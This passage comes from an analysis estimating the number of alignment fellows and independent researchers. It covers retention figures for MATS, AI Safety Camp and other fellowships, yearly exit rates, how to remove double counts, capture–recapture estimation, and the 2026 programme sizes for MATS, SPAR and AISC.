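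A much rougher check looked at people with early-career grants from LTFF. Someone on the EA Forum spent less than 20 minutes looking up about 18 of them and found at least 14 (78%) doing relevant work, but did not trace the other four. "Relevant" covered AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism, the movement behind several of these funders, so the number doing alignment research may have been much lower. Another user pointed out that people who win grants are the most persistent and accomplished applicants, so they don't represent everyone who tries to enter the field.

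### Alumni of MATS

MATS has followed up its fellows more often than any other programme covered here. In early to mid-2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The often-quoted figure of 78% combines these two groups.

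The 85 or so who didn't reply could have been doing anything. If none of them was doing alignment work, the share for all alumni was

0.46 × 0.78 ≈ 36%.

If all of them were, it was

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 ≈ 90%.

The same calculation gives a range of 13% to 67% for the share working independently. A larger survey with the same response rate would leave these ranges just as wide, because the uncertainty comes from people who didn't respond, not from random sampling.

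The true share is probably between the two extremes. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey from an alignment programme, so 78% is probably too high. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the true share was 57%.

Late replies can give some indication of how people who never reply differ from those who do. In the 2024 data, one of 72 respondents was working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. Two more alumni from the same cohorts who had worked on capabilities replied in September, too late for the main analysis. Adding them would raise the share from 1.4% to 4.1%. MATS considers the higher figure misleading because it includes only those two late replies and leaves out several from other alumni. Comparing all the late replies with the early ones would be more informative.

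#### The 2024 extension

MATS also followed up the 36 fellows on its four-month extension, which ran from April to July 2024. All worked full-time and none dropped out, although some may have started late. This supports counting an extension at its full length. About five months after it ended, 18 fellows told MATS what they were doing.

Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, one was a founder, and one was gaining experience in industry. The number at organisations is less clear. MATS's summary gives 6% at technical safety organisations (one person), while a later passage gives about 17% at established organisations (three people). These may be different categories, but the outcomes add up to 18 people only with the higher figure.

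Some of the six independents may not have planned to stay independent. Near the end of the extension, 16 fellows gave their career plans, and about 43% ranked joining an existing safety organisation first. Several were later doing independent research while they looked for a permanent post, so some of them will probably move onto a staff list within a year.

The three people without jobs could belong in the count. MATS classed people as employed if they had any paid position in a company, university or other programme. Someone without a paid position could still be doing alignment research while living on savings, and they would count as an independent researcher under the hours rule.

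#### The 2025 survey and the 80% claim

In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS said about 80% of its alumni were working "directly in AI safety/security". It had supported 446 fellows by then, so 80% would be about 357 people. MATS doesn't explain where the percentage comes from, but in 2024 it said it was looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the figure is based on that search, it covers more alumni than a survey would, but it still includes people in security, policy and management who do no alignment research.

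The claim probably doesn't come from the survey MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025. An unsigned analysis of the survey's 123 replies appears in an evaluation of how MATS selected its summer 2026 cohort. In the summary, the share of respondents at AI safety organisations is "50–80%+", but in the table above it, which covers 106 people from the fourth cohort onwards, the share is 83% to 100% for each cohort, or about 101 of the 106 overall.

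The table also lists about 86 of the 106 as working at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. In the latest group, 94% are listed at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. Few people have two such employers, so either the categories overlap or the data contain an error. Blank answers can't explain the high percentages, because the analysis treated a blank as a "no".

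The table is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 follow-up. All four respondents from that year's extension appear under frontier labs, but in December 2024 MATS had found only one fellow from that extension who had joined a frontier lab, in a role unrelated to safety. The others could have moved since, but four people out of 36 are too few to tell.

Even a correct table would exaggerate retention. About a third of the 106 respondents belonged to the eighth cohort, which by MATS's numbering began in summer 2025. They were still in the programme, on an extension or only just out of it when they answered. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were also more likely to reply, so the results should be treated as close to an upper limit. Only 123 of around 446 alumni replied, so even if every respondent had stayed, the survey could confirm retention for only 28% of alumni.

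The funding column may be more useful for counting grantees. Of the 20 respondents whose last programme was the fourth or fifth cohort or the 2024 extension, 18 had received funding since MATS, compared with 16 of the 63 from the seventh and eighth cohorts. The recent alumni had less time to apply, and many may have been on extensions that MATS paid for. Most of the older alumni who replied received a grant after the fellowship, so many people appear on a cohort list and later in a grant record.

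### Two methods at AI Safety Camp

Surveys and public records can give very different pictures of the same programme. Holton and Yagudin used both to assess AI Safety Camp. In their survey, 17 of 24 respondents (71%) had a job or side project related to AI safety. They also traced 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project and any work that followed from it. Eight of the 21 had plausibly changed career.

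Part of the difference comes from who replied. The 24 respondents were about a tenth of the 249 people who had attended any camp, so the share of all attendees still involved could be anywhere from 7%, if everyone else had left the field, to 97%, if everyone else had stayed.

The two methods also measured different things. The survey counted anyone with a side project, even one that took two hours a month. The figure of 21 excludes anyone who had published before the camp, however active they are now, and anyone who works without publishing. About 48 of the 101 participants had published something on AI or AI safety at some point, so around 27 published participants are not among the 21, and some of them had probably been researchers all along. The 21 would still include a participant who wrote one paper the year after the camp and then quit.

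Holton and Yagudin arrived at eight by excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. They wanted to estimate how many researchers the camp had created, which would help a donor decide whether to support it. Someone counting researchers doesn't need to know what caused each person to enter the field. A retention rate of 8% would therefore leave out many people who are still working, and 71% would include many who have left or do very little.

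Even people who know a programme well can miss outcomes when they trace its participants through public records. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, an alumnus couldn't find their own project's LTFF funding in the organisers' list of grants. The organiser who replied had also missed two of the four alumni working at Apollo Research.

### Profiles from nine fellowships

The broadest follow-up is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos Network, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS. Clay estimated from their LinkedIn profiles that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He called this result "directional" because he had produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who qualified. He told a reader who asked that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety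 and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

The sample probably over-represents people who stayed in the field. It includes only those who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have moved to another field may have less reason to do so. It also counts people still in a fellowship as retained, and about 11% went on to another fellowship afterwards. It may miss some independent researchers, since those living on savings may not keep their profiles up to date.

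Clay's 80% also includes many people outside alignment research. Around a third of the profiles come from GovAI, Talos, Tarbell and IAPS, which focus on policy or journalism. He estimated that another 4.5% of the fellows were at frontier labs but not explicitly on a safety team.

His 218 MATS profiles cover about half of the 446 fellows in the programme's own total. He found that the average fellowship retained people at about the same rate as MATS. The table below shows the range that results from applying his 80% to those profiles and leaving the other fellows unknown. It repeats the calculation for the other follow-ups.

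| Follow-up | Outcome known | All participants | Share among those known | Possible share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | About 157 | 78% in alignment work | 36–90% |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 18 | 36 | 83% in at least some safety work | 42–92% |
| Clay's MATS profiles | 218 | About 446 | About 80% in AI safety | 39–90% |
| AISC survey | 24 | About 249 | 71% with safety work or a side project | 7–97% |

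Most of the shares are close to 80%, but this is weak evidence that 80% is right. All four sources reach people who stayed more easily than people who left, so the shares could all be too high for the same reason. The sources also use different definitions, and the stricter ones would give lower figures for the same people. For example, counting only full-time work lowers the extension figure from 83% to 61%.

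### Staying in the field without staying independent

Independent researchers can take a job at an organization and keep working on alignment. Lucius Bushnaq, one of LTFF's 2023 grantees, was a research scientist at Apollo Research by the time of Holton and Yagudin's assessment. He should stay in a count of the whole field, but a count of independents should remove him when the job begins so that he isn't counted again as Apollo staff.

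If the replies to MATS's 2024 survey were representative, 49% of alumni had moved to an organisation or internship, 29% were independent and 22% were doing something else. An estimate of the number now independent would be 2.7 times too large if it counted 78% of past fellows, which is the first two groups combined.

The 29% also includes people who took a job after MATS and later left it to work alone, and it leaves out people who were independent for a year before being hired. The extension follow-up found a similar share, 33%, after only five months. This is only weak evidence that the independent share falls slowly, because the two groups are from different cohorts and one fewer independent among the 18 people in the later cohort would have lowered its share to 28%.

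### From a retention figure to a yearly exit rate

A retention figure needs a length of time before it can be used in a count. If the same proportion of people leaves each year, and a share R remains after t years, then

yearly exit rate = 1 − R^(1/t).

For example, if half of a cohort remains after three years, the yearly exit rate is 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21%. Dividing the 50% loss by three would give 17%, which is too low because each year's departures come from a smaller group.

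The alumni in MATS's 2024 survey had finished between roughly half a year and two years earlier. Taking 15 months as the average, 78% retention gives

1 − 0.78^(1/1.25) ≈ 18% a year.

The exit rate would be 22% if the alumni had finished an average of one year before the survey, and 12% if the average were two years. Missing replies affect the rate more. It would be 56% if the share who stayed were at its lower limit of 36%, and 8% if that share were at its upper limit of 90%. In the middle case, where people who didn't reply were half as likely to have stayed as those who did, the exit rate is 36%.

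Short follow-ups give misleading exit rates. Of the 18 extension fellows, 83% were doing at least some safety work after five months. That converts to a yearly exit rate of 35%, which implies that only 58% would remain after 15 months. The 2024 survey found 78% at about that point. Different cohorts and biased replies may explain some of the gap, but it is also likely that people without a job after five months were between positions and later returned. The conversion counts them as having left for good. A follow-up after at least a year is better for estimating exit rates.

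Nobody appears to have published how many of the same group of fellows were still in the field after one, two and three years, though Clay lists this among the questions his data could answer. Until someone publishes these figures, it is reasonable to assume that 20% of those still in the field leave each year, with 10% and 35% as alternatives. The share of independents who stop working independently each year should be higher, because it also includes those who find jobs in the field.

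Even a good estimate for past years may be wrong for 2026. In 2024, MATS fellows generally needed money from LTFF or Open Philanthropy to join the extension, but the programme now funds it. That probably makes it easier for fellows to keep working for the first year. Continuing has become harder for independent researchers who relied on repeated LTFF grants.

### Lists that only grow

Some counts add each new cohort and never remove anyone. The table shows the effect for a programme that brings in 100 people at the start of each year. The 10% and 20% columns show possible rates of exit from the field. The 40% column shows an illustrative rate for independents, who may leave the field or take a job.

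| Year | Nobody removed | 10% leave each year | 20% leave each year | 40% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 271 | 244 | 196 |
| 5 | 500 | 410 | 336 | 231 |
| 9 | 900 | 613 | 433 | 247 |

After nine years, about as long as LTFF was open, the uncorrected list is more than twice the number of active people at a 20% exit rate and 3.6 times that number at 40%. The list keeps growing by 100 a year even when the number of active people has almost stopped rising.

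Growth can hide this error. If the number of newcomers rises by 30% a year and 20% of the people already there leave each year, the uncorrected list settles at about 1.7 times the true number. The list then appears to track the field's growth correctly, but that ratio starts rising again when recruitment slows.

An analyst can reduce the problem by recording when each person was last known to be working. Someone last seen two years ago is less likely to still be active than the exit rate alone suggests, because nobody has seen them since. Suppose 20% of active researchers stop each year, and an active researcher leaves some public trace, such as a post or a grant, in half of all years. Out of 100 people who were active two years ago, 64 would still be active (100 × 0.8 × 0.8), but only 16 of them would have left no trace in either year. Another 20 would have stopped at the start of the first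 year, and 16 at the start of the second, of whom 8 would have left no trace while they were active. That makes 44 unseen people, of whom 16, or 36%, would still be working.

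## Removing double counts and estimating who is on no list

A list can still contain the same person several times after the analyst has removed everyone who left the field. McAleese double-counted Alignment Forum authors and Apart Research in this way. Independent researchers are especially easy to count twice, because one person may go through a camp, a fellowship, a grant and a job within two years and appear in a different source each time.

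### Four ways to count one person twice

Some people attend several programmes. One respondent quoted in *MATS alumni impact analysis*, the write-up of the 2024 survey, was working on an interpretability project at AISC, and so would be on both the MATS and AISC lists. People also return to the same programme. A commenter on Clay's post found that an average of 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, which would be 12 people in a cohort of 120.

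A grant may pay for a fellowship extension. In March 2024 LTFF gave Aidan Ewart $23,159 for a four-month extension to MATS's fifth programme, according to Zhang. An analyst who adds LTFF's records to MATS's list of extension fellows would count those four months of work twice. Ewart's earlier part-time grant, counted from the month after the award, ran until April 2024, so Ewart would be counted three times that month. If the part-time work is counted as a fifth of a full week, the three entries add up to 2.2 FTE. Such duplicates should be rarer in 2026, because MATS now funds its own extensions.

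A host organisation may list a fellow or grantee as its own. LTFF paid Shashwat Goel for three months of MATS research with the Center for AI Safety, so Goel could appear on a grant list, a cohort list and a team page. Vanessa Kosoy's case is different because two funders split the stipend. Bergal and colleagues describe a $100,000 grant that covered half of it for two years, while MIRI paid the other half. Counting Kosoy as full-time under both funders gives four person-years instead of two.

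A program's alumni may since have taken jobs, which puts them on staff lists too. Lucius Bushnaq attended AISC and received LTFF grants before joining Apollo Research, so adding together AISC alumni, LTFF grantees and Apollo's staff would count Bushnaq at least three times.

All four cases inflate the headcount, but they don't all inflate the amount of work:

| Case | Headcount | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
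| Successive programmes | Too high | Correct, if the dates don't overlap |
| Grant for a fellowship extension | Too high | Too high |
| Fellow also on a host's list | Too high | Too high |
| Alumnus with a job elsewhere | Too high | Too high if the analyst assumes the independent work continued |

Simply deleting repeated names is therefore a mistake. In its analysis of the 2025 alumni survey, MATS assigned each respondent only to the latest cohort they attended. That works for a table of where people are now, but a count of person-years made the same way would leave out the months they spent in earlier cohorts.

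### How many fellows attend another programme

Clay's dataset gives the best available measure of how much cohort lists overlap. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he found that 139 of 647 alumni (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before the fellowship he was studying and 72 had done one after. Those figures add up to 13 more than 139, so 13 people had done both.

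The 647 people therefore held at least 799 fellowship places. Adding up complete lists for every programme they attended would overcount them by at least 23%. The true overlap is probably larger, because Clay used LinkedIn profiles and thought people were much less likely to list less competitive programmes there.

People who do more than one fellowship tend to do MATS later. Of the 218 MATS alumni in the dataset, 33 had done another fellowship first and 15 did one afterwards. At ERA, 8 had done another first and 17 did one afterwards. Among technical programmes, direct moves to or from MATS most often involved SPAR (13 people), AISC (9) and ARENA (7). ARENA is a taught course in the engineering skills that alignment research needs. Under the rule that taught courses don't count as research, an analyst who leaves ARENA out from the start won't double-count people for attending both it and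 MATS.

The rows for Clay's nine programmes add up to 665, 18 more than his total of 647, probably because some people attended more than one programme and appear in more than one row. If nobody appears in more than two rows, 18 people would have been counted twice.

But 18 can't be the number who attended two of the nine. Clay's list of the strongest links includes 43 direct moves between pairs of these programmes, 13 of them between GovAI and ERA. If each person were in the row for every programme they attended, the rows would add up to about 43 more than the total. The row for IAPS, a policy fellowship, has only four people with another fellowship, although Clay found nine direct moves between IAPS and GovAI. He may have put many people in only one row, or the table may contain errors. The difference shows only that adding the rows overstates the headcount by 18, or about 3%.

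### Matching names and capping each month

The analyst starts by giving each person an identifier and attaching every version of their name to it, because an exact match on names will miss some duplicates. Holton and Yagudin mention an AISC alumnus called Rai (Michael) Pokorny, who could be listed as "Rai" in one source and "Michael" in another. Jay Bailey's 2022 grant of $79,120 from LTFF is listed under Bailey's name, but the 2023 grant for Bailey's work is listed under AI Safety Support.

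Different people can share a name, so a match needs a second field that agrees. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) describes how drug services in Bristol link their clients' records by full name, date of birth and sex, and check alternative spellings and known aliases. Alignment sources rarely give a date of birth, but many give a research topic, mentor, university or forum username. If the names match but no second field is available, the analyst can mark the match as possible and calculate the total with and without it.

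The analyst next builds a table with one row per person per month. Each source has a column for the share of full-time work it implies, and a final column holds the share the analyst accepts. Ewart's row for April 2024 would have 0.2, 1 and 1 in the source columns and 1 in the final column.

No figure in the final column should exceed 1.0 FTE. Applying this cap each month catches duplicates that the OECD's annual limit misses. If two sources each list the same six months of full-time work, the year's total is 1.0, which is within the annual limit, but the correct figure is 0.5. The cap has to cover paid jobs as well as independent work, or someone who moved from a grant to a company could still count as two people.

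A monthly cap of 1.0 per person does not catch two half-time records of the same project, because they add up to 1.0. The analyst should therefore first merge records that describe the same work, then use the cap for any conflicts that remain.

Here are ten invented entries for one year. An FTE-month is one month of full-time work.

| Source | Name | Topic | Months | Share | FTE-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
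| Fellowship | Ana Ruiz | Interpretability | January–March | 1 | 3 |
| Fellowship extension | Ana Ruiz | Interpretability | April–September | 1 | 6 |
| Grant | A. Ruiz | Interpretability | April–September | 1 | 6 |
| Camp | Ben Okafor | Agent foundations | January–April | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fellowship | Benjamin Okafor | Agent foundations | June–August | 1 | 3 |
| Fellowship | Mei Tan | Evaluations | June–August | 1 | 3 |
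| Host's team page | Mei Tan | Evaluations | June–August | 1 | 3 |
| Forum | Mei Tan | Agent foundations | October–December | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Grant | Carl Weiss | Honesty | January–June | 1 | 6 |
| Company staff page | Carl Weiss | Honesty | May–December | 1 | 8 |

Before matching, there appear to be ten people and 40.5 FTE-months of work, or 3.4 person-years. Suppose the analyst confirms that the two Okafors are the same person, that the Mei Tan who posts on the forum is not the fellow, and that Weiss stopped working on the grant when the job began.

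| Person | FTE-months before | FTE-months after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | 15 | 9 | The grant paid for the extension |
| Okafor | 4 | 4 | None to the work, since the programmes didn't overlap |
| Tan, the fellow | 6 | 3 | The host listed the fellow too |
| Tan, the forum author | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| Weiss | 14 | 12 | The grant and the job overlapped in May and June |
| Total | 40.5 | 29.5 | |

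The corrected total is five people and 2.5 person-years. Eight of the 29.5 FTE-months come from Weiss's job, which leaves 1.8 person-years for fellows and independent researchers. The headcount fell by half, and the amount of work fell by about a quarter.

Matching on exact names alone would have given six people. It would have counted Ruiz and Okafor twice each and merged the two Tans into one person. Because these errors partly cancel, a plausible headcount doesn't prove that the matching is right.

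### Estimating the people on no list

Once the names are matched, the overlap between two lists can be used to estimate how many people are on neither. This method is called capture–recapture, and biologists developed it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of all the fish.

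Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, give the basic formula. If *n₁* people are on one list, *n₂* are on the other and *m* are on both, the estimated population is *n₁n₂/m*. That tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when *m* is zero. The Chapman formula reduces the first problem and avoids the second:

estimated population = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

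Suppose 60 people are on a list of grantees, 40 are on a list of forum authors and 12 are on both. The formula gives

61 × 41/13 − 1 ≈ 191.

The lists contain 88 different people, and about 103 more are missing from both, for an estimated total of 191. If the analyst had overlooked three of the 12 matches, the estimated total would have been 249. Missed matches raise the estimate, and false matches lower it. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study that matched lists of deaths in Yemen, warns of the same effect.

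Capture-recapture assumes that nobody enters or leaves the population between the lists, that the analyst matches people accurately, that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other, and that everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list (Wesson, Das and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating a Targeted Minimum Loss-Based Estimator for Capture-Recapture Analysis*).

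Unequal chances of being listed can bias the estimate in either direction. In a hypothetical population of 200 researchers, half are well connected and have a 50% chance of being on each list, while the other half work alone and have a 10% chance. Each list would contain about 60 people, with 26 on both. The formula would give 137, an underestimate, because the well-connected researchers tend to appear on both lists.

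Now suppose that half the 200 have a 50% chance of joining a full-time fellowship and a 10% chance of joining a part-time camp, and that these chances are reversed for the other half. Each list again contains about 60 people, but only 10 are on both. The estimate is 337, which is too high because the two programmes attract different people.

### What MATS and AISC appear to show

Clay's data make it tempting to apply the formula to alignment researchers. He had 218 MATS alumni and found nine links with AISC, and Holton and Yagudin's assessment gives 249 AISC participants. That leads to

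219 × 250/10 − 1 = 5,474,

or about 5,500 people. Only about 460 of them would be on either list. Even if every assumption held, the small overlap would leave a 95% range of roughly 2,400 to 8,600.

The main problem is the nine. It is the number of people who went directly from one programme to the other, and it leaves out anyone who did something else in between. Nobody compared the two lists by name. Some MATS alumni may also have left AISC off their LinkedIn profiles. A larger overlap would lower the estimate sharply:

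| People assumed to be on both lists | Estimated population |
|---|---|
| 9 | 5,474 |
| 18 | 2,881 |
| 27 | 1,954 |
| 45 | 1,189 |

The last row counts all 45 MATS alumni with another fellowship in Clay's data as AISC alumni. That is certainly too many, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the overlap between MATS and AISC, which nobody has measured.

The population wasn't closed either. AISC held its first camps before MATS existed, so someone who attended one and then left the field had no chance of becoming a MATS fellow. This makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. There may also be an error in the other direction. Clay's profiles include recent MATS cohorts, so some of the nine may have attended later camps than the ones Holton and Yagudin counted and not be among the 249.

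The lists were also not independent. AISC gives people experience that helps them apply to MATS, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. But AISC suits people who are working or studying, while MATS usually requires 40 hours a week. This reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The data don't show which effect is larger.

Researchers who would never apply to either programme are a more basic problem. They have no chance of being on either list, so the overlap between the lists gives no information about them. Someone who works alone and lives on savings may well be in this group.

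The formula estimates how many people could have ended up in either programme over several years, including those who have since left the field, taken a job or moved to another subject. Even a correct result would therefore not be a count of the independent researchers working now, and certainly not of FTEs.

### How well the method has worked elsewhere

Statisticians have argued about capture–recapture for nearly two centuries. Binette and Steorts recount that Adolphe Quetelet, a pioneer of social statistics, gave up a version of it after a critic questioned its assumptions. Today it is commonly used to count people who are hard to survey, such as drug users and victims of trafficking, and in most of those cases nobody knows the true number.

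Wesson and colleagues found an exception in San Francisco, where the health department keeps a nearly complete register of residents living with HIV. The register contained 12,507 people at the end of 2019. They tried to estimate that total from three of the lists that feed into the register, which together held 2,584 people. The best-fitting standard model gave 6,536, about half the true number, with a 95% interval of 3,179 to 18,010. A newer method that adjusts for characteristics such as age, ethnicity and risk group gave 13,523, which is 8% too high.

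The newer method did worse on some subgroups. It estimated 1,262 women when the register had 743, and 3,536 white patients when there were 6,569. Using it to count conceptual researchers alone would probably produce similar errors, and would also require details about each person that alignment sources rarely provide.

Analysts often add a third list so that they can allow for links between pairs of lists. Three lists give seven observed groups, such as people on the first and third lists only, but a model that allows for every possible link has eight numbers to estimate. The analyst therefore still has to make an assumption that the data can't test.

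Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, showed how much that assumption can matter. They used lists of 192,551 problem drug users in England from treatment services, arrests and probation. Four models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing between models selected the one that gave 927,000, more than three times the published estimate. Experts considered the 927,000 figure infeasible.

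One problem was that police and probation services send people to treatment. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured". Because one service passed them to another, their appearance on the second list doesn't help estimate how many people are on neither list. LTFF's grants for MATS extensions work in much the same way. Ewart received one because he was already at MATS. Comparing MATS's fellows with all LTFF grantees would therefore make the overlap too large and the estimated population too small.

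Jones and colleagues advise removing likely referrals before the analysis. This is easier for alignment grants than for drug treatment, because the programme is often mentioned in the purpose line. The analyst can remove extension grants from the grant list, keep the fellows on the cohort list and then calculate the overlap.

The Bristol study tried this. With the full lists, five models fitted equally well and gave estimates from 2,740 to 6,890 people who inject drugs. Jones and colleagues then removed direct referrals and people who were already in treatment when the year began, which made the estimates much more consistent. But the simplest model now gave 2,350, fewer than the 2,450 people the services had already identified. They settled on 2,770 only after adding data on housing and drug-related deaths and requiring the total to be at least as large as the known number.

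That estimate adds only 13% to the number of people already on a list. The calculation from MATS and AISC would add more than 1,000%, so any mistake in its assumptions would distort the total far more.

A government can still find a rough estimate useful. Britain published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015, when organisations had identified 2,744. Bernard Silverman, who produced the estimate, later checked it against other models. He reported in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) that a small proportion of these models gave rather different answers.

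| Population | People on the lists | Estimates | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco residents with HIV | 2,584 | 6,536 (standard model), 13,523 (newer method) | 12,507 |
| Problem drug users in England | 192,551 | 288,000 to 927,000 | Unknown |
| People who inject drugs in Bristol | 2,450 | 2,740 to 6,890, then 2,770 after corrections | Unknown |
| Victims of modern slavery in Britain | 2,744 | 10,000 to 13,000 | Unknown |

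A small overlap also makes the estimate less precise. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven Cambodian cities, reports this problem with single-digit numbers of matches. An estimate based on nine links between MATS and AISC would have the same problem.

### Checking coverage with a known group

The closest comparison to counting alignment researchers is a count of people in effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* had about 2,500 respondents. To estimate what share of the community they represented, the researchers checked how many members of groups of known size had taken the survey. They found that 39% of people polled on a chat server for three organisations had taken it, as had 40% of active EA Forum users and 43% of regular attendees at local groups.

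Those groups consist mostly of highly engaged people, so Rethink Priorities assumed that the survey had reached a smaller share of everyone else. It estimated about 6,500 people in total, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000. An earlier calculation had used members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity. Only 19% of them had taken the survey, which implied a community of 13,000, twice the other estimate. The researchers thought this was a poor comparison because many pledgers weren't involved in the community.

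An analyst counting alignment researchers could run a similar check on a group found without programme lists, such as the people at a conference or shared office. They would ask who had done at least 100 hours of independent research that year and look those people up in the table.

The analyst should calculate coverage separately for full-time researchers and for those who are part-time or unpaid. Suppose the table has 90 people funded to work full-time and 60 who are part-time or unpaid. The comparison group has 20 of each, and the analyst finds 15 of the full-time researchers in the table but only 5 of the others. Coverage is then 75% and 25%, so the estimates are 120 and 240, for a total of 360. Using the average coverage of 50% for everyone would give 300.

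The part-time figure would still be very uncertain. Finding three of the 20 instead of five would raise it from 240 to 400, and finding eight would lower it to 150. People who attend conferences are also easier to find in other sources than people who work alone at home, so the check will probably overstate coverage and make the total too low.

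## A worked estimate for one year

The data are better for 2026 than for 2025, because most of the large programmes have dates for 2026 and several have reported recent participant numbers. The data on individual grants are weaker, because the best records of how long grants lasted come from earlier years. The estimate below covers fellows and independent researchers in technical and conceptual alignment, and counts their work in person-years.

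### Starting from a single number

In a review from May 2026, Weronika Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes that year. The figure appears in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of how 17 programmes measure their results. If every fellow worked full-time for 12 weeks, they would supply

2,000 × 12/52 ≈ 460 to 2,500 × 12/52 ≈ 580 person-years.

McAleese counted about 600 technical FTEs at organisations in 2025. There are three to four times as many fellows, but their work would come to slightly fewer FTEs.

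The two totals overlap, so their sum of more than 1,000 FTEs is not a reliable estimate of the field's size. McAleese's table already includes some fellowship programmes, and organisations may list the fellows they host as staff. Some fellows also become staff within the year, and adding the totals would count anyone who did so in 2026 as both a fellow and a full-year employee. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full-time. McAleese's count is also for the previous year and leaves out governance, which many fellows work on.

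The assumption of full-time work is also badly wrong. About 900 of the year's fellowship places were at SPAR, where the midpoint of the expected hours is 12.5 a week, and about 150 were at AI Safety Camp, at ten hours a week. With 2,250 fellows, the middle of Żurek's range, correcting the hours for only those two programmes lowers the total from 519 person-years to about 357. The correct figure could be higher or lower, because one can't tell from Żurek's number how many fellows went on to an extension or worked on other subjects.

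### Programme by programme

#### MATS

The summer 2026 cohort is the best documented. Out of 2,203 applicants, 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), and the programme takes about 120 fellows per cohort. The same analysis breaks the offers down by research track:

| Track | Offers |
|---|---|
| Empirical | 107 |
| Theory | 36 |
| Technical governance | 20 |
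| Policy and strategy | 17 |
| Compute infrastructure | 6 |
| Sum of the tracks | 186 |
| People with an offer | 126 |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so adding the tracks together overstates the number of people by 48%. At least 85% of those with offers had chosen the empirical track, so the estimate uses 85% as the share of fellows who do alignment research. The true share could be higher, because some of the others had probably chosen theory, or lower, because someone who chose both empirical research and policy may have ended up with a policy mentor.

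The estimate assumes another 120 fellows for the ten-week autumn cohort. The winter cohort must have had fewer than 120, because the summer 2026 cohort was the largest up to then, so the estimate assumes 90 fellows for 12 weeks. It also assumes 90 for the summer 2025 cohort, whose extensions ran into 2026.

Extensions should be counted separately. MATS says they start about two weeks after the main programme and that about 80% of the fellows who apply are accepted. If nearly everyone applies, that is consistent with 75% of all fellows continuing. Assuming six-month extensions and the same calendar each year, 2026 includes the last 10 weeks of the summer 2025 fellows' extensions, all 26 weeks of the winter fellows' extensions, and the first 16 weeks of the summer 2026 fellows' extensions. The autumn cohort's extensions fall almost entirely in 2027.

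Together, extensions account for slightly more work in 2026 than the three main programmes, and they are easier to overlook. MATS's *Winter 2026* lets fellows do the extension in Berkeley, in London or remotely, so a count of people in one office would miss many of them.

#### SPAR

SPAR has far more participants than any other programme here. Kairos, the non-profit that runs it, gives figures of more than 400 mentees per round and two rounds a year in its job advert *Head of SPAR*. It expected to accept "well over 500" for the autumn 2026 round (Kairos, 2026). The estimate uses 400 and 500.

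The second number is a forecast, and SPAR's forecasts have been too low before. In its call for applications for autumn 2025, SPAR planned to accept over 200 mentees, but Kairos later reported that the round had 309. If SPAR exceeded its forecast by another hundred mentees, that would add only about 3.5 person-years of alignment research.

The spring round ran for 13 weeks, from 16 February to 16 May. SPAR said projects typically need 5 to 20 hours a week, but nobody seems to have published the average. The midpoint of 12.5 hours is 31% of a 40-hour week, though the average could be well below that if most mentees are students with a full timetable.

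Many of the projects weren't about alignment. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) lists about 58 projects on alignment, evaluations and control, 18 on interpretability, 45 on policy and governance, and others on security, biosecurity, philosophy and AI welfare. These add up to 166, but the round had just over 130 projects, so some must be listed in more than one area. Alignment's share is about 45% if the first group includes every interpretability project and about 58% if it includes none, so the estimate uses half.

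The number of projects is also a poor estimate of the number of people, because in 2025 SPAR let mentees take on several projects, and organisers stepped in only when someone had committed to more than 30 hours a week.

#### AI Safety Camp

The 2026 edition of AI Safety Camp had 27 public projects, according to the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, an entry in an online events listing. Estimating the number of participants requires a ratio from another source. The 2024 edition had 26 projects and either 130 or 159 participants, depending on the count, which suggests 135 to 165 people in 2026. The camp's fundraising appeal proposed supporting more than 150 people if it could host 40 projects, a ratio that would give only about 100 people for 27 projects. However, the appeal's figure may cover only people who wanted a stipend, so this estimate uses 150 participants,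 which is within the range based on 2024.

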